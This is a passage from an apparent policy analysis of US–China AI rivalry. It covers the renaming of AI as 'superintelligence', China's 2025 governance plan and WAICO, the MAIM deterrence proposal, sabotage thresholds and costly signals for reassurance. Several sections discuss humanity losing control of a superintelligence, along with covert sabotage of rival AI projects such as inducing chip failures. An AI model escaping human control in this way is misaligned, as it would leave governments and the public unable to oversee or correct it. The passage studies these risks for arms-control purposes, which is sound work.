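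CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites both governments for the news of the channel but only the White House for the agreement on the name. Xi may have accepted the term in conversation, or Chinese officials may have let the Americans use it. Either way, Beijing did not adopt it. The Qiushi essay used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout, and in November Phoenix TV put the Chinese word for "superintelligence" in quotation marks in a headline about Bessent.

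The new name can be confusing, as the November chip rule shows. The rule's title refers to "Advanced Semiconductors", but the Commerce Department announced it as a rule on remote access to "American Super Intelligence Technology". The technology is rented computing power, which can train an advanced model or run a chatbot.

Mutual restraint requires a line between AI that both countries may build and superintelligence that neither may try to build alone. If officials use one word for both, a promise not to seek "super intelligence" could be read as covering all AI, including translation programs, or as covering nothing specific. Inspectors would not know what to look for, and a government accused of breaking the promise could say it had meant something else.

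The same problem affects attempts to read American intentions. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" from mid-September. About a week later, at the UN, he changed it to "whoever wins super intelligence wins". He was probably only using a new name for AI, but to someone who takes "superintelligence" in its older sense, the new version sounds like a declaration that the United States is racing for decisive superiority.

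An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose that before September, the probability that an American official document would name superintelligence as its subject was 0.3 if Washington was making a bid for dominance and 0.03 if it was only competing. The likelihood ratio would be 10, so seeing such a document would raise a Chinese analyst's belief in a bid from 30% to about 81%. After the renaming, officials would use the word in either case, so the ratio would be close to 1 and the belief should stay near 30%. An analyst who missed the change would still raise it to about 81% because of a routine title.

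Conversely, analysts who know about the renaming may learn to ignore the word and miss a document that really does announce a superintelligence project. American and Chinese experts had already put "terminology clarification" on the agenda of their unofficial talks, according to Xiao and colleagues.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States could lose a race to superintelligence, or that the race could end in war or with humanity losing control of AI. They think Washington could still avoid a race, because "China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence."

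Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and that China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They quote the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors believe the story, but technology companies also benefit from it when they lobby against regulation. Rendall and colleagues take the sale of H200 chips to China as a sign that even Washington has not raced consistently. They fear that American talk of a race could push Beijing into one.

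The paper's sources on China's conduct date from April 2025 to April 2026, before the Qiushi essay and Xi's speech on loss of control. It also cites a contrary NBC News report from October 2025, which found that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Washington has also changed its conduct, issuing the rule on remote access the month after the paper came out.

The claim covers only what China does "at any rate in public", and a secret project would be hard to see. The lack of secrecy is also weaker evidence in AI than it was with nuclear weapons, because companies sell AI to the public while they develop it.

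China may also be holding back because it lacks chips. If so, its behaviour would change only when it had enough computing power, and its present restraint is weak evidence of what it would do then.

Even if China is not racing, it may still fear that the United States is. A country that expects to lose a race has reason to slow its rival, by sabotage or negotiation, instead of racing. A change in how Beijing treats its own laboratories would be clearer evidence that it had come to see superintelligence as decisive. It might, for example, stop them from publishing their best models or move scarce chips from many companies into one protected project.

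## China's 2025 action plan for global AI governance

On July 26, 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at an annual conference in Shanghai. In it, China calls AI "an international public good" and asks countries to share data, software and computing infrastructure.

Beijing had been developing the plan's ideas for almost two years, though the timing made it look like an answer to Washington. The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) traces the plan to an initiative that Xi announced in October 2023. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) had already referred to AI's "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness", and the 2025 plan repeats those four words in the same order. The text is therefore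 weak evidence of how Beijing reacted to the American plan, but better evidence of what it wanted after nearly three years of chip controls.

### What the thirteen points propose

The official English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), has thirteen points. Some concern industry, public services and energy use. The proposals that matter most for relations with the United States are these:

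| Subject | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Safety | Assess risks, sort AI systems into risk levels, test them, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses |
| Open source | Build open-source communities across borders, share technical documents and allow the "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources" |
| Computing infrastructure | Build power supplies, networks and data centres faster, and adopt a unified system of standards for computing power |
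| Technical standards | Work through existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, with a strong role for industry |
| United Nations | Treat the UN as the "main channel" and quickly start two new bodies, a scientific panel and a global dialogue |
| Developing countries | Set up joint laboratories, training programmes, shared datasets and events that match AI suppliers with customers |

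The plan is non-binding, sets no deadlines for these proposals and commits no funding. It does not name the United States or mention export controls, but its second point calls for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which plainly covers American chip rules.

The word "non-sensitive" in the open-source proposal is a concession, because it implies that governments may keep sensitive technology to themselves. Washington defends its chip controls the same way. The disagreement is then about how much technology counts as sensitive, as in the Chinese complaint that Washington "overstretches" national security. Beijing also defined sensitivity broadly in its October 2025 rare-earth controls, less than three months after asking others to remove barriers.

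### Li Qiang's warning

Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second to Xi, opened the conference. English-language reports translate the best-known sentence of his speech in two ways. Cyprus Mail's *China’s Premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (2025), a Reuters report, says Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* translates the phrase as "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises". Only the Dawn version includes Li's condition that this would happen if countries engaged in "technological monopolies, controls and blockage". Li was warning about the effects of a policy, not predicting that AI would inevitably end up in a few hands.

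Li did not name the United States in his speech either, but he complained of a chip shortage and restrictions on the exchange of talent. He also called for the early creation of global rules, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025).

Li's speech, an authoritative source because he is premier, expresses a fear that a few rich countries and companies will keep AI to themselves. That would be unfair to everyone else, but it is a different danger from one state being able to dictate terms to its rivals. China already had some of the world's best models, so it was arguably one of the few countries Li was describing. His warning worked best as an appeal to countries with no AI industry. He had reason to make it whether Chinese leaders feared American dominance or merely resented the chip controls.

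### Military AI, training limits and inspections

A government could follow all thirteen points of the plan and still make a bid for dominance, because the plan proposes no limit on training the most advanced models, offers no way to check what a country's laboratories are doing, and contains nothing about military AI. The closest it comes to such a check is a proposal for "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which countries might accept one another's tests. That could make it easier to sell AI products abroad, but it would not let inspectors into a data centre.

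In the plan, Chinese leaders asked for access to technology rather than limits on the projects that might give the United States a decisive lead. If they had expected such a lead soon, they could have used the plan to seek those limits. Their choice is some evidence that they did not see an American bid for dominance as imminent in mid-2025.

The silence may have other explanations. Beijing may have expected Washington to refuse any limits, and limits would have bound Chinese laboratories too. Foreign inspections would also be hard to reconcile with the plan's stated principle of respect for national sovereignty. And diplomats had a separate place to discuss weapons, since the UN General Assembly passes its own resolutions on military AI (Magliveras, 2026).

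Beijing released two more plans on the same themes at the 2026 conference. One covers data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The other covers AI ethics and includes different levels of control for different risks, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

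### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In the same speech, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On July 16, 2026, 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. The first group included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and Kenya, with Belarus and Serbia from Europe, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project on Chinese technical standards. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on July 30 and 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

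Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. The organization is meant to make AI available to all, widen international cooperation, narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not, and address risks together. It may deal only with civilian AI. A council of member states will decide by consensus, or by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails, and a secretariat will carry out its decisions. Any state may apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice. Companies and individuals may contribute money if the council approves.

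The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature did so on November 6, 2026, according to the decision published by Beijing Daily. Three days later, Xinhua reported, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify and that the organization had 38 founding members. Guo still spoke of preparations to set it up. WAICO's design can be compared with different accounts of Beijing's motives, but the organization has not yet done enough for anyone to judge its conduct.

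### A counterweight to American dominance

George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains that includes Japan, Britain and India. He summarizes the Chinese message as "China will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology" (Ng and Chan 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that a Chinese research institute similarly contrasted a Chinese path of openness with an American one of export controls and exclusive blocs.

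This reading explains Li's warning, the call to remove technology barriers and the preference for the UN, whose General Assembly gives the United States one vote, like every other member. It does not explain the proposals on energy efficiency and public services well.

WAICO would be a sensible response to American commercial and diplomatic dominance, because it could reduce the market for American products and make it harder for Washington to recruit other countries to its export controls. It would do little against a bid for decisive military superiority. Few of its members apart from China have much computing power, so the group could not offset a sudden American lead in advanced AI.

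### An offer to manage shared risks

The plan's tenth point, on safety, is the best evidence that Beijing's offer was sincere. Its proposals for risk testing, threat warnings and emergency response would help every country, including the United States. A *Nature* editorial quoted in Briefly's *China is leading the world on AI governance* urged governments to join the proposed organization, arguing that it was in all countries' interests.

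Beijing could also point to progress at the UN. On August 26, 2025, the General Assembly created two bodies that the Chinese plan had supported, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, Xinhua reported. The panel's 40 experts assess AI's risks and opportunities and report to the dialogue. Iraq, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, called for fair access to AI, and Denmark welcomed the two bodies on behalf of the European Union. The Chinese plan contributed little to their creation, because UN members had already prepared for them in a 2024 digital agreement, but China was supporting bodies that it could not run alone.

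WAICO fits this explanation less well. When the countries signed, CCTV News listed three priorities for the organization: helping developing countries build up their AI, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. The founding agreement mentions risks, but managing them was not among these priorities. The broadcaster also assured countries that joining would place no unnecessary constraints on their AI development. An organization meant to control dangerous AI would have to constrain someone's AI development, and it would need the United States as a member. Beijing may have chosen to raise the gravest risks with Washington directly, as it began to do in 2026.

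### A bid for influence and markets

In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) argues that Beijing wants the world's rules for AI to reflect the Communist Party's preference for state control. Basu, who studies digital sovereignty at Leiden University, expects China to build agreement among WAICO's members and then use it to coordinate their positions at the UN. Chinese companies would benefit too. Huawei and others already supply important parts of the AI systems of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, often more cheaply than Western competitors.

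This account explains more of the plan's provisions than any other. The 2025 plan includes events that match suppliers with customers, and this matching became one of WAICO's main functions. Common standards for computing power could favour Chinese equipment if Chinese engineers write them. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and asks whether WAICO's members will adopt Chinese standards by default.

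The open-source proposals are harder to explain as a way to gain control. A country that has downloaded a model can keep running it, and can alter it, whatever Beijing decides. Basu warns that Chinese models may censor discussion of protest wherever they run, but a user with enough skill could retrain an open one. But many WAICO members lack that skill and may depend on Chinese firms to operate the models. Free models can also create customers for chips and cloud services. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that China intends to dominate the next phase of AI by making open models the global default.

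The three explanations are compatible, since a government shut out of the best chips has good reason to look for friends and customers elsewhere. But the plan mostly emphasizes access, adoption and standards, which take many years to produce results. That emphasis fits the view of Chinese experts such as Di and Xue, who expect a long contest over whose technology the world uses.

### Two offers to other countries

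The American and Chinese plans compete most directly over what they offer to the rest of the world.

| Question | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| How should other countries get AI? | Allies should buy a full set of American products, from chips to applications. | All countries should share open models, data and training. |
| What about restrictions? | Allies should adopt American export controls. | Countries should remove technology barriers. |
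| Who should set standards? | American standards should spread with American infrastructure. | International standards bodies should do more. |
| What are international bodies for? | The United States should counter Chinese influence in them. | The UN should be the main channel for governing AI. |

The contrast is less sharp than the table suggests. The American plan also encourages open models, although the leading American laboratories keep their best ones closed. China sells networks and data centres as well as giving models away. By August 2026 its free models had become a strong selling point. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked behind only two Claude models on one index and cost much less to run than the leading American systems.

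China's direct aid has been modest. In July 2026 Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning system. The training comes to fewer than ten places a year per country if divided evenly among more than a hundred developing countries.

Some governments welcomed the Chinese offer. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI's future, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", which is close to what Li had said a year earlier.

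Support from developing countries is broad but may be shallow. Basu wrote in May 2026 that they had not backed Beijing's proposed institutions. Within three months, more than 30 had signed the WAICO agreement, but signing required very little of them, and CCTV News stressed that members remained free to work with others. India and the Philippines have joined Pax Silica and are not on SESEC's list of WAICO members. India's World points out that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country was among the founders. Basu expects most developing countries to take what is useful from China, the European Union and the United States without adopting any one power's vision.

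American officials have promoted American products rather than a rival organization. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", meaning everything from chips upwards. Basu reports that the American delegation spoke of "dominance" of that stack. A Chinese official could take this to confirm Li's warning about monopoly. In context, though, "dominance" referred to market share, which García Herrero thinks China is also seeking with its open models.

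## What the readings imply for mutual restraint

Under a regime such as MAIM, in which rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, a state has to act before it knows for certain what its rival is doing, because waiting until superintelligence exists would be too late. How Beijing reads the American buildup could therefore determine whether the threat deters a real bid or leads to attacks on ordinary data centres.

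### A simple rule for sabotage

Suppose that a state sabotages a rival's project whenever

belief in a dominance bid × expected loss > cost of acting

The loss is what the state expects to suffer if its rival's bid for dominance succeeds. The harm from acting against the bid includes retaliation, lost trade and the danger of a wider war. If the loss is 100 and the harm from acting is 40, in invented units, the state acts once it believes the chance that its rival is making such a bid is above 40%.

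Ordinary competition can push a fearful government past that threshold. The table uses the earlier illustrative likelihood ratios of 1.125 for a factory subsidy and 2 for a new chip restriction.

| Starting belief in a dominance bid | After one factory subsidy | After one chip restriction | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 18% | 20% |
| 30% | 33% | 46% | 49% |
| 38% | 41% | 55% | 58% |

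A government that starts at 10% stays well below the threshold. One that starts at 30% crosses it after a single chip restriction, and one that starts at 38% crosses it after a single factory subsidy.

Washington cannot know Beijing's threshold for an attack. If Chinese leaders thought that an American success would cancel their nuclear deterrent, they might put the loss at 200, and the threshold would fall to 20%. If they expected to catch up within a few years, they might put the loss at 50, and the threshold would rise to 80%. American officials who overestimated the threshold could provoke an attack with a restriction they thought safe. If they underestimated it, they might expect an attack that Beijing was not considering, and prepare for it in ways that alarmed Beijing.

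The rule assumes that sabotage prevents the whole loss. If sabotage prevented only half of it, the threshold would double to 80%, and if it prevented less than 40 units, acting would never be worthwhile. The rule also treats the decision as a single choice, although a government can wait for better intelligence or start with a small cyberattack. Leaders also disagree and seldom attach numbers to their fears. An American superintelligence that nobody controlled would endanger China even if Washington had no wish to dominate, so Beijing might act on how advanced a project was, whatever its purpose.

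### What each view would mean for the regime

If Chinese leaders believe that Washington is seeking dominance, they start close to the threshold or above it. If they are wrong, a regime of mutual restraint would produce constant false alarms, because every new data centre or chip rule would seem to confirm their belief. If they are right, the alarms would be justified and the threat of sabotage would be serving its purpose. Outsiders could not tell from the alarms alone whether the leaders were right.

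If Beijing saw the buildup as ordinary competition, it would expect American companies to build data centres for paying customers, and could reserve its threats for a separate project to build superintelligence. That line would be workable. The main danger would be that Beijing would fail to notice a bid for dominance, since the US government could take over computing capacity that companies had built for profit.

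If Beijing's conduct does not depend on American measures, Washington would gain nothing by promising restraint. In that case, each country would hold back only while the other could wreck its AI project, so better protection for either side's data centres could end the arrangement. Even restraint based on force alone would depend on perception, because Chinese leaders would have to know which act would bring an attack and believe that Washington would carry it out.

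### Whether a rival could see the forbidden act

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, wrote an influential critique of MAIM. Mazarr repeats its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that governments would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack. Each side would search the other's AI programme for ambiguous signs, and the three feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

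In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why such signs would mislead:

- Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but new algorithms may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025.
- A breakthrough could come too quickly for a rival to detect it and respond.
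- At least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, some of them at several sites.
- Spying on a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets, so the monitoring could itself cause a crisis.

Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for dominance, and order sabotage. Chinese officials could make the same mistake about Stargate. Arnold also describes how each side might strike first because it expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to success.

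Nuclear weapons were easier to detect than a superintelligence would be. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how British and American aircraft caught radioactive debris from the first Soviet bomb in paper filters. Some senior American officials still doubted the evidence. The first superintelligence would probably leave no such trace, and people might take time to agree that it existed.

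Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They have a point, since China could attack an American project without having heard of MAIM. They argue that MAIM would reduce the danger by adding inspections, talks about red lines, and gradual escalation that gives the other side time to back down.

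They also propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, long enough for a rival to intervene. They also don't think a red line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be.

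The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks, because both sides can see when a power grid has failed, while autonomous research would happen inside a data centre and could develop gradually. Laboratories in both countries already use AI to build AI or plan to, so there may be no clear point at which their research becomes autonomous.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that the plan for inspections is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state cannot credibly threaten to punish an act that it could detect only with those inspections. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at advanced chipmaking or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can observe more easily. That would reduce the risk of missing a bid for dominance, but it would forbid much of what both countries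 now regard as normal competition.

MAIM's proponents have not always described its targets consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "destabilizing" AI projects, but *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the same proposal, says that states may sabotage "competing AI projects". Read literally, the second phrase would cover any rival laboratory.

Hendrycks and Khoja also expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as they understand the stakes, as they came to accept nuclear deterrence. In the sabotage rule, that would lower the cost of acting. If the cost fell from 40 to 25, the threshold would fall to 25%, and a government that started at 30% would already have reason to attack. This would help deter a real bid but also make false alarms more dangerous.

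### Whether China would expect to lose everything

The threshold also depends on how much Chinese leaders think they would lose. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, reviews the arguments on this point in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The paper divides the prediction behind MAIM into three claims and gives Delaney's own estimate for each.

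| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. | about 70% |
| If so, China will sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months. | about 60% |
| If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. | about 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that threats or acts of sabotage would stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. Delaney uses "near-total disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power.

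Chinese spies could probably follow American progress, which supports the first claim. But Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Even with accurate reports from inside a laboratory, Beijing would not know what the finished system could do. Delaney also lists the objection, which James Fearon also makes, that nuclear forces might survive even a superintelligence.

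On the second claim, Beijing might expect to copy American advances quickly enough to avoid a large gap, or it might fear retaliation. Cyberattacks between rivals are already common, but missile strikes on civilian data centres would break with all current practice. The third claim could fail if Washington thought Beijing was bluffing. China has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action, so American officials might not recognise a serious one.

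In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country whose AI systems did all of its AI research could turn a lead of months into a very large one.

They also assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to this possibility as American ones. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by MAIM's originators, made a similar assumption when it predicted that Xi would threaten sabotage if the United States came close to a superintelligence that could improve itself. The public record gives this little support. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official perceptions agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. The Qiushi essay on an intelligence explosion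 appeared later, but it treated AI itself as the danger and did not discuss an American victory.

If Chinese leaders expect only a moderate loss, their threshold for sabotage is high. False alarms would then be rare, but Washington would also have little sabotage to fear, so MAIM would deter less. Delaney points out that people who prefer MAIM to an American race have reason to make China more concerned about superintelligence. If they succeeded, Beijing would also be more likely to attack over an ordinary measure it had misread.

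### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs which motivate a race to superintelligence also show why it would fail. Someone who wants the United States to race must believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that rival governments understand this. If both beliefs are true, three dangers follow:

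1. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it or steal its results.
2. The country could lose control of a system stronger than any army. This would be more likely than usual, because only very rapid progress could give one country such a lead.
3. The few people in charge of the system would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which could end the democracy that the project was supposed to defend.

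They consider three ways Washington might race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. Washington might keep the project secret, but its energy use, construction and supply chains would probably reveal it. Finally, China might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

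Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race even if it were sure the other would show restraint. Beijing's reading of American intentions therefore matters much more in a trust dilemma.

One of their examples shows how much depends on such beliefs. In it, Washington thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, so it sees a 10% risk of disaster in building one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers an equal disaster. A government concerned only with its own survival would build. It would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, or if the danger of war raised the risk of building above 20%.

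Katzke and Futerman think even very imperfect inspections could support an agreement, because racing is so much worse than restraint. That is true only if leaders fully account for the risks of war and of losing control of the AI. The argument also assumes that states mainly want security. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake might accept the risks, and a Chinese leadership that did not expect superintelligence to be decisive would have less reason either to race or to sign a treaty against racing.

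*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the threats of sabotage under MAIM would never bring the two sides to a stable balance, in which neither could gain by changing its strategy, and that uncertainty would lead to miscalculation.

### Chinese responses to MAIM

Few Chinese writers, if any, seem to have responded to MAIM by name, at least in publications that are easy to find abroad, though specialist journals or restricted papers may discuss it. In the published debate, most predictions of what Beijing would do come from Americans.

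Some Chinese scholars have discussed the same dangers without mentioning the MAIM proposal. In the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian writes that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons or lose them. This resembles the fear behind MAIM, but Qi proposes a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first rather than sabotage of AI projects.

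Other Chinese experts worry about accidents that look like attacks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that a government might have little time to tell a technical failure from deliberate hostility. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a similar warning from American and Chinese experts that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

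MAIM could make this problem worse. Covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often, looks like ordinary faults. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat can deter even if nobody can identify the saboteur. But once both governments expected sabotage, either might blame the other for an accidental malfunction and retaliate.

Beijing would also have political reasons to distrust the proposal. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as attempts to hold China back. China-US Focus describes a habit of judging any joint initiative first by whether it favours the other side. Chinese officials could easily conclude that MAIM favours the United States, because the paper proposing it combines deterrence with chip tracking and advice on keeping the United States competitive.

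China could still deter an American project with threats of its own, whether or not it accepted MAIM. But some of MAIM's safeguards work only if both sides know what they are for. A Chinese analyst who did not know about the advice to build data centres far from cities might mistake a remote one for the desert compound that Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a bid for dominance.

Fortified data centres could cause a similar misunderstanding. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the AI industry more resilient so that a rival gains less by attacking it, and Mazarr would disperse and harden the industry's sites. MAIM's supporters think such protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Washington could not know how Beijing would interpret these measures unless the two governments had discussed them.

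### Definition, observation and room to compete

Any form of mutual restraint requires both governments to define the forbidden act in the same way. "Seeking superintelligence" is too ambiguous while American documents use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Each of the more precise definitions also has a drawback.

| Forbidden act | How well a rival could observe it | What both countries could still do |
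|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous AI research on a large scale | Poorly without inspectors or spies, because it happens inside data centres | Build chip factories and data centres, and sell most AI services |
| Concentrating enough computing power to train the most advanced models | Better, because large sites are visible, although their use is not | Make chips and run smaller data centres |
| Making the most advanced chips | Better still, because few factories can do it | Use existing chips and make older types |

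The two governments need some way to observe whichever act they choose. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that arms control is rare because inspections have to prove that a state is complying without exposing its other secrets. For AI, Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the computers that train the most advanced models apart from those that run military AI. They concede that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

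The arrangement also needs to allow measures other than the forbidden act. If both governments agreed in advance that factory subsidies were allowed, a new subsidy would be about equally likely with or without a dominance bid, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The fearful government's estimate of the probability of a dominance bid would then stay at about 38% instead of crossing the 40% threshold.

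## Measures that could reassure Beijing

If the United States were only competing, it would want Beijing to know that, because a Chinese government that feared a bid for dominance might sabotage ordinary data centres. Assurances from American officials would not settle the matter, since they would say the same thing if the United States were seeking dominance. They would need a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would be unwilling to take.

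### How costly signals work

The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied the idea of costly signals to the security dilemma in an article in 2000 and a book on trust in 2005. He calls a state trustworthy if it would rather cooperate than exploit another state's cooperation. A trustworthy state may still refuse to cooperate if it thinks the other side probably is not, so each state has a minimum level of trust below which it will not take the risk.

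Invented numbers show where that minimum comes from. Suppose Beijing values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both countries at 1, and holding back while Washington races at 0. If p is the probability that Washington will hold back, then:

- restraint is worth 3p to Beijing
- racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p

If being left behind has a payoff of 0 for Beijing, restraint is its better choice when it sees more than a 50% chance that it can hold back without falling behind. If Beijing thinks being left behind would be a catastrophe, with a payoff of −4, that chance has to exceed about 83%. The more decisive Chinese leaders expect superintelligence to be, the more reassurance they will need.

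A concession can raise p, Beijing's estimate of the probability that the United States is competing rather than seeking dominance, if only a trustworthy state would make it. Suppose a competitive United States would gain 30 units of benefit from being believed, and one seeking dominance would gain 20 from lulling Beijing. Either would give up 10 units to be believed, so Beijing would learn nothing from a concession of that size. Only the competitive one would give up 25, and neither would give up 35.

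Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev. Western governments had discounted Soviet talk of peace for decades. In 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more missiles than the United States and admitted foreign inspectors. He then withdrew from Afghanistan and announced a cut of 500,000 troops. Western leaders gradually changed their minds, because a Soviet Union planning to attack Europe would not have given up so much.

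AI makes it harder for Washington to reassure Beijing credibly. If superintelligence could bring permanent dominance, a government seeking dominance would accept almost any expense or embarrassment to keep its rival calm. The most useful signals would therefore be steps that make a bid for dominance less likely to succeed, such as giving up secrecy or computing power.

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applies four kinds of costly signal to AI:

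- **Tying hands:** Leaders make public commitments that would embarrass them if they broke them, such as a promise to test AI models.
- **Sunk costs:** The government pays at the start, for example by requiring licences for AI algorithms.
- **Installment costs:** It keeps paying over time, as with continuing checks on the chips in data centres.
- **Reducible costs:** It pays at the start but can recover some of the expense later, as with research that makes models easier to understand.

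*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* traces the distinction between tying hands and sinking costs to a 1997 article by James Fearon. Much of this theory concerns threats. A government that means to carry out a threat often loses little by making it in public. Reassurance usually requires even an honest government to give up weapons, secrets or freedom of action that it would need if its rival turned out to be hostile.

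### Seven possible measures

| Measure | What it would show about Washington | Cost to Washington | How Beijing could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared limit on training runs | It is not racing to superintelligence | Very high, because it has the most computing power to give up | Chip counts, electricity use and inspectors |
| Reporting or inspection of large data centres | It is not hiding a project at the listed sites | High, because visits could expose secrets | Satellite images, power records and visits |
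| Published criteria for export controls | Its restrictions have a limit | Moderate, because it could not tighten them as freely | Comparing licence decisions with the criteria |
| Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions | It wants to avoid an accidental nuclear war | Low | Hardly at all |
| Exchanges on testing models before release | It takes dangerous failures seriously | Low for methods, high for detailed results | Repeating the tests on released models |
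| Notification of AI incidents | It does not want an accident mistaken for an attack | Low until it has something embarrassing to report | Comparing alerts with what spies and journalists find |
| An end to official talk of dominance | Very little | Low | Reading speeches and documents |

A limit on training runs would be the strongest signal, because a government seeking superintelligence would probably have to break it. The two governments could set the limit in computing operations, the measure used in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations to the American government. A data centre with 100,000 chips similar to Nvidia's H200, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40% of capacity, would take about 29 days to reach that figure. Anyone who knew how many chips a site held could estimate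 the largest run it could have completed in a given period. To find out whether the chips had trained a model or served customers, Beijing would need inspectors or reliable records. The governments would also need to revise the limit regularly, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation.

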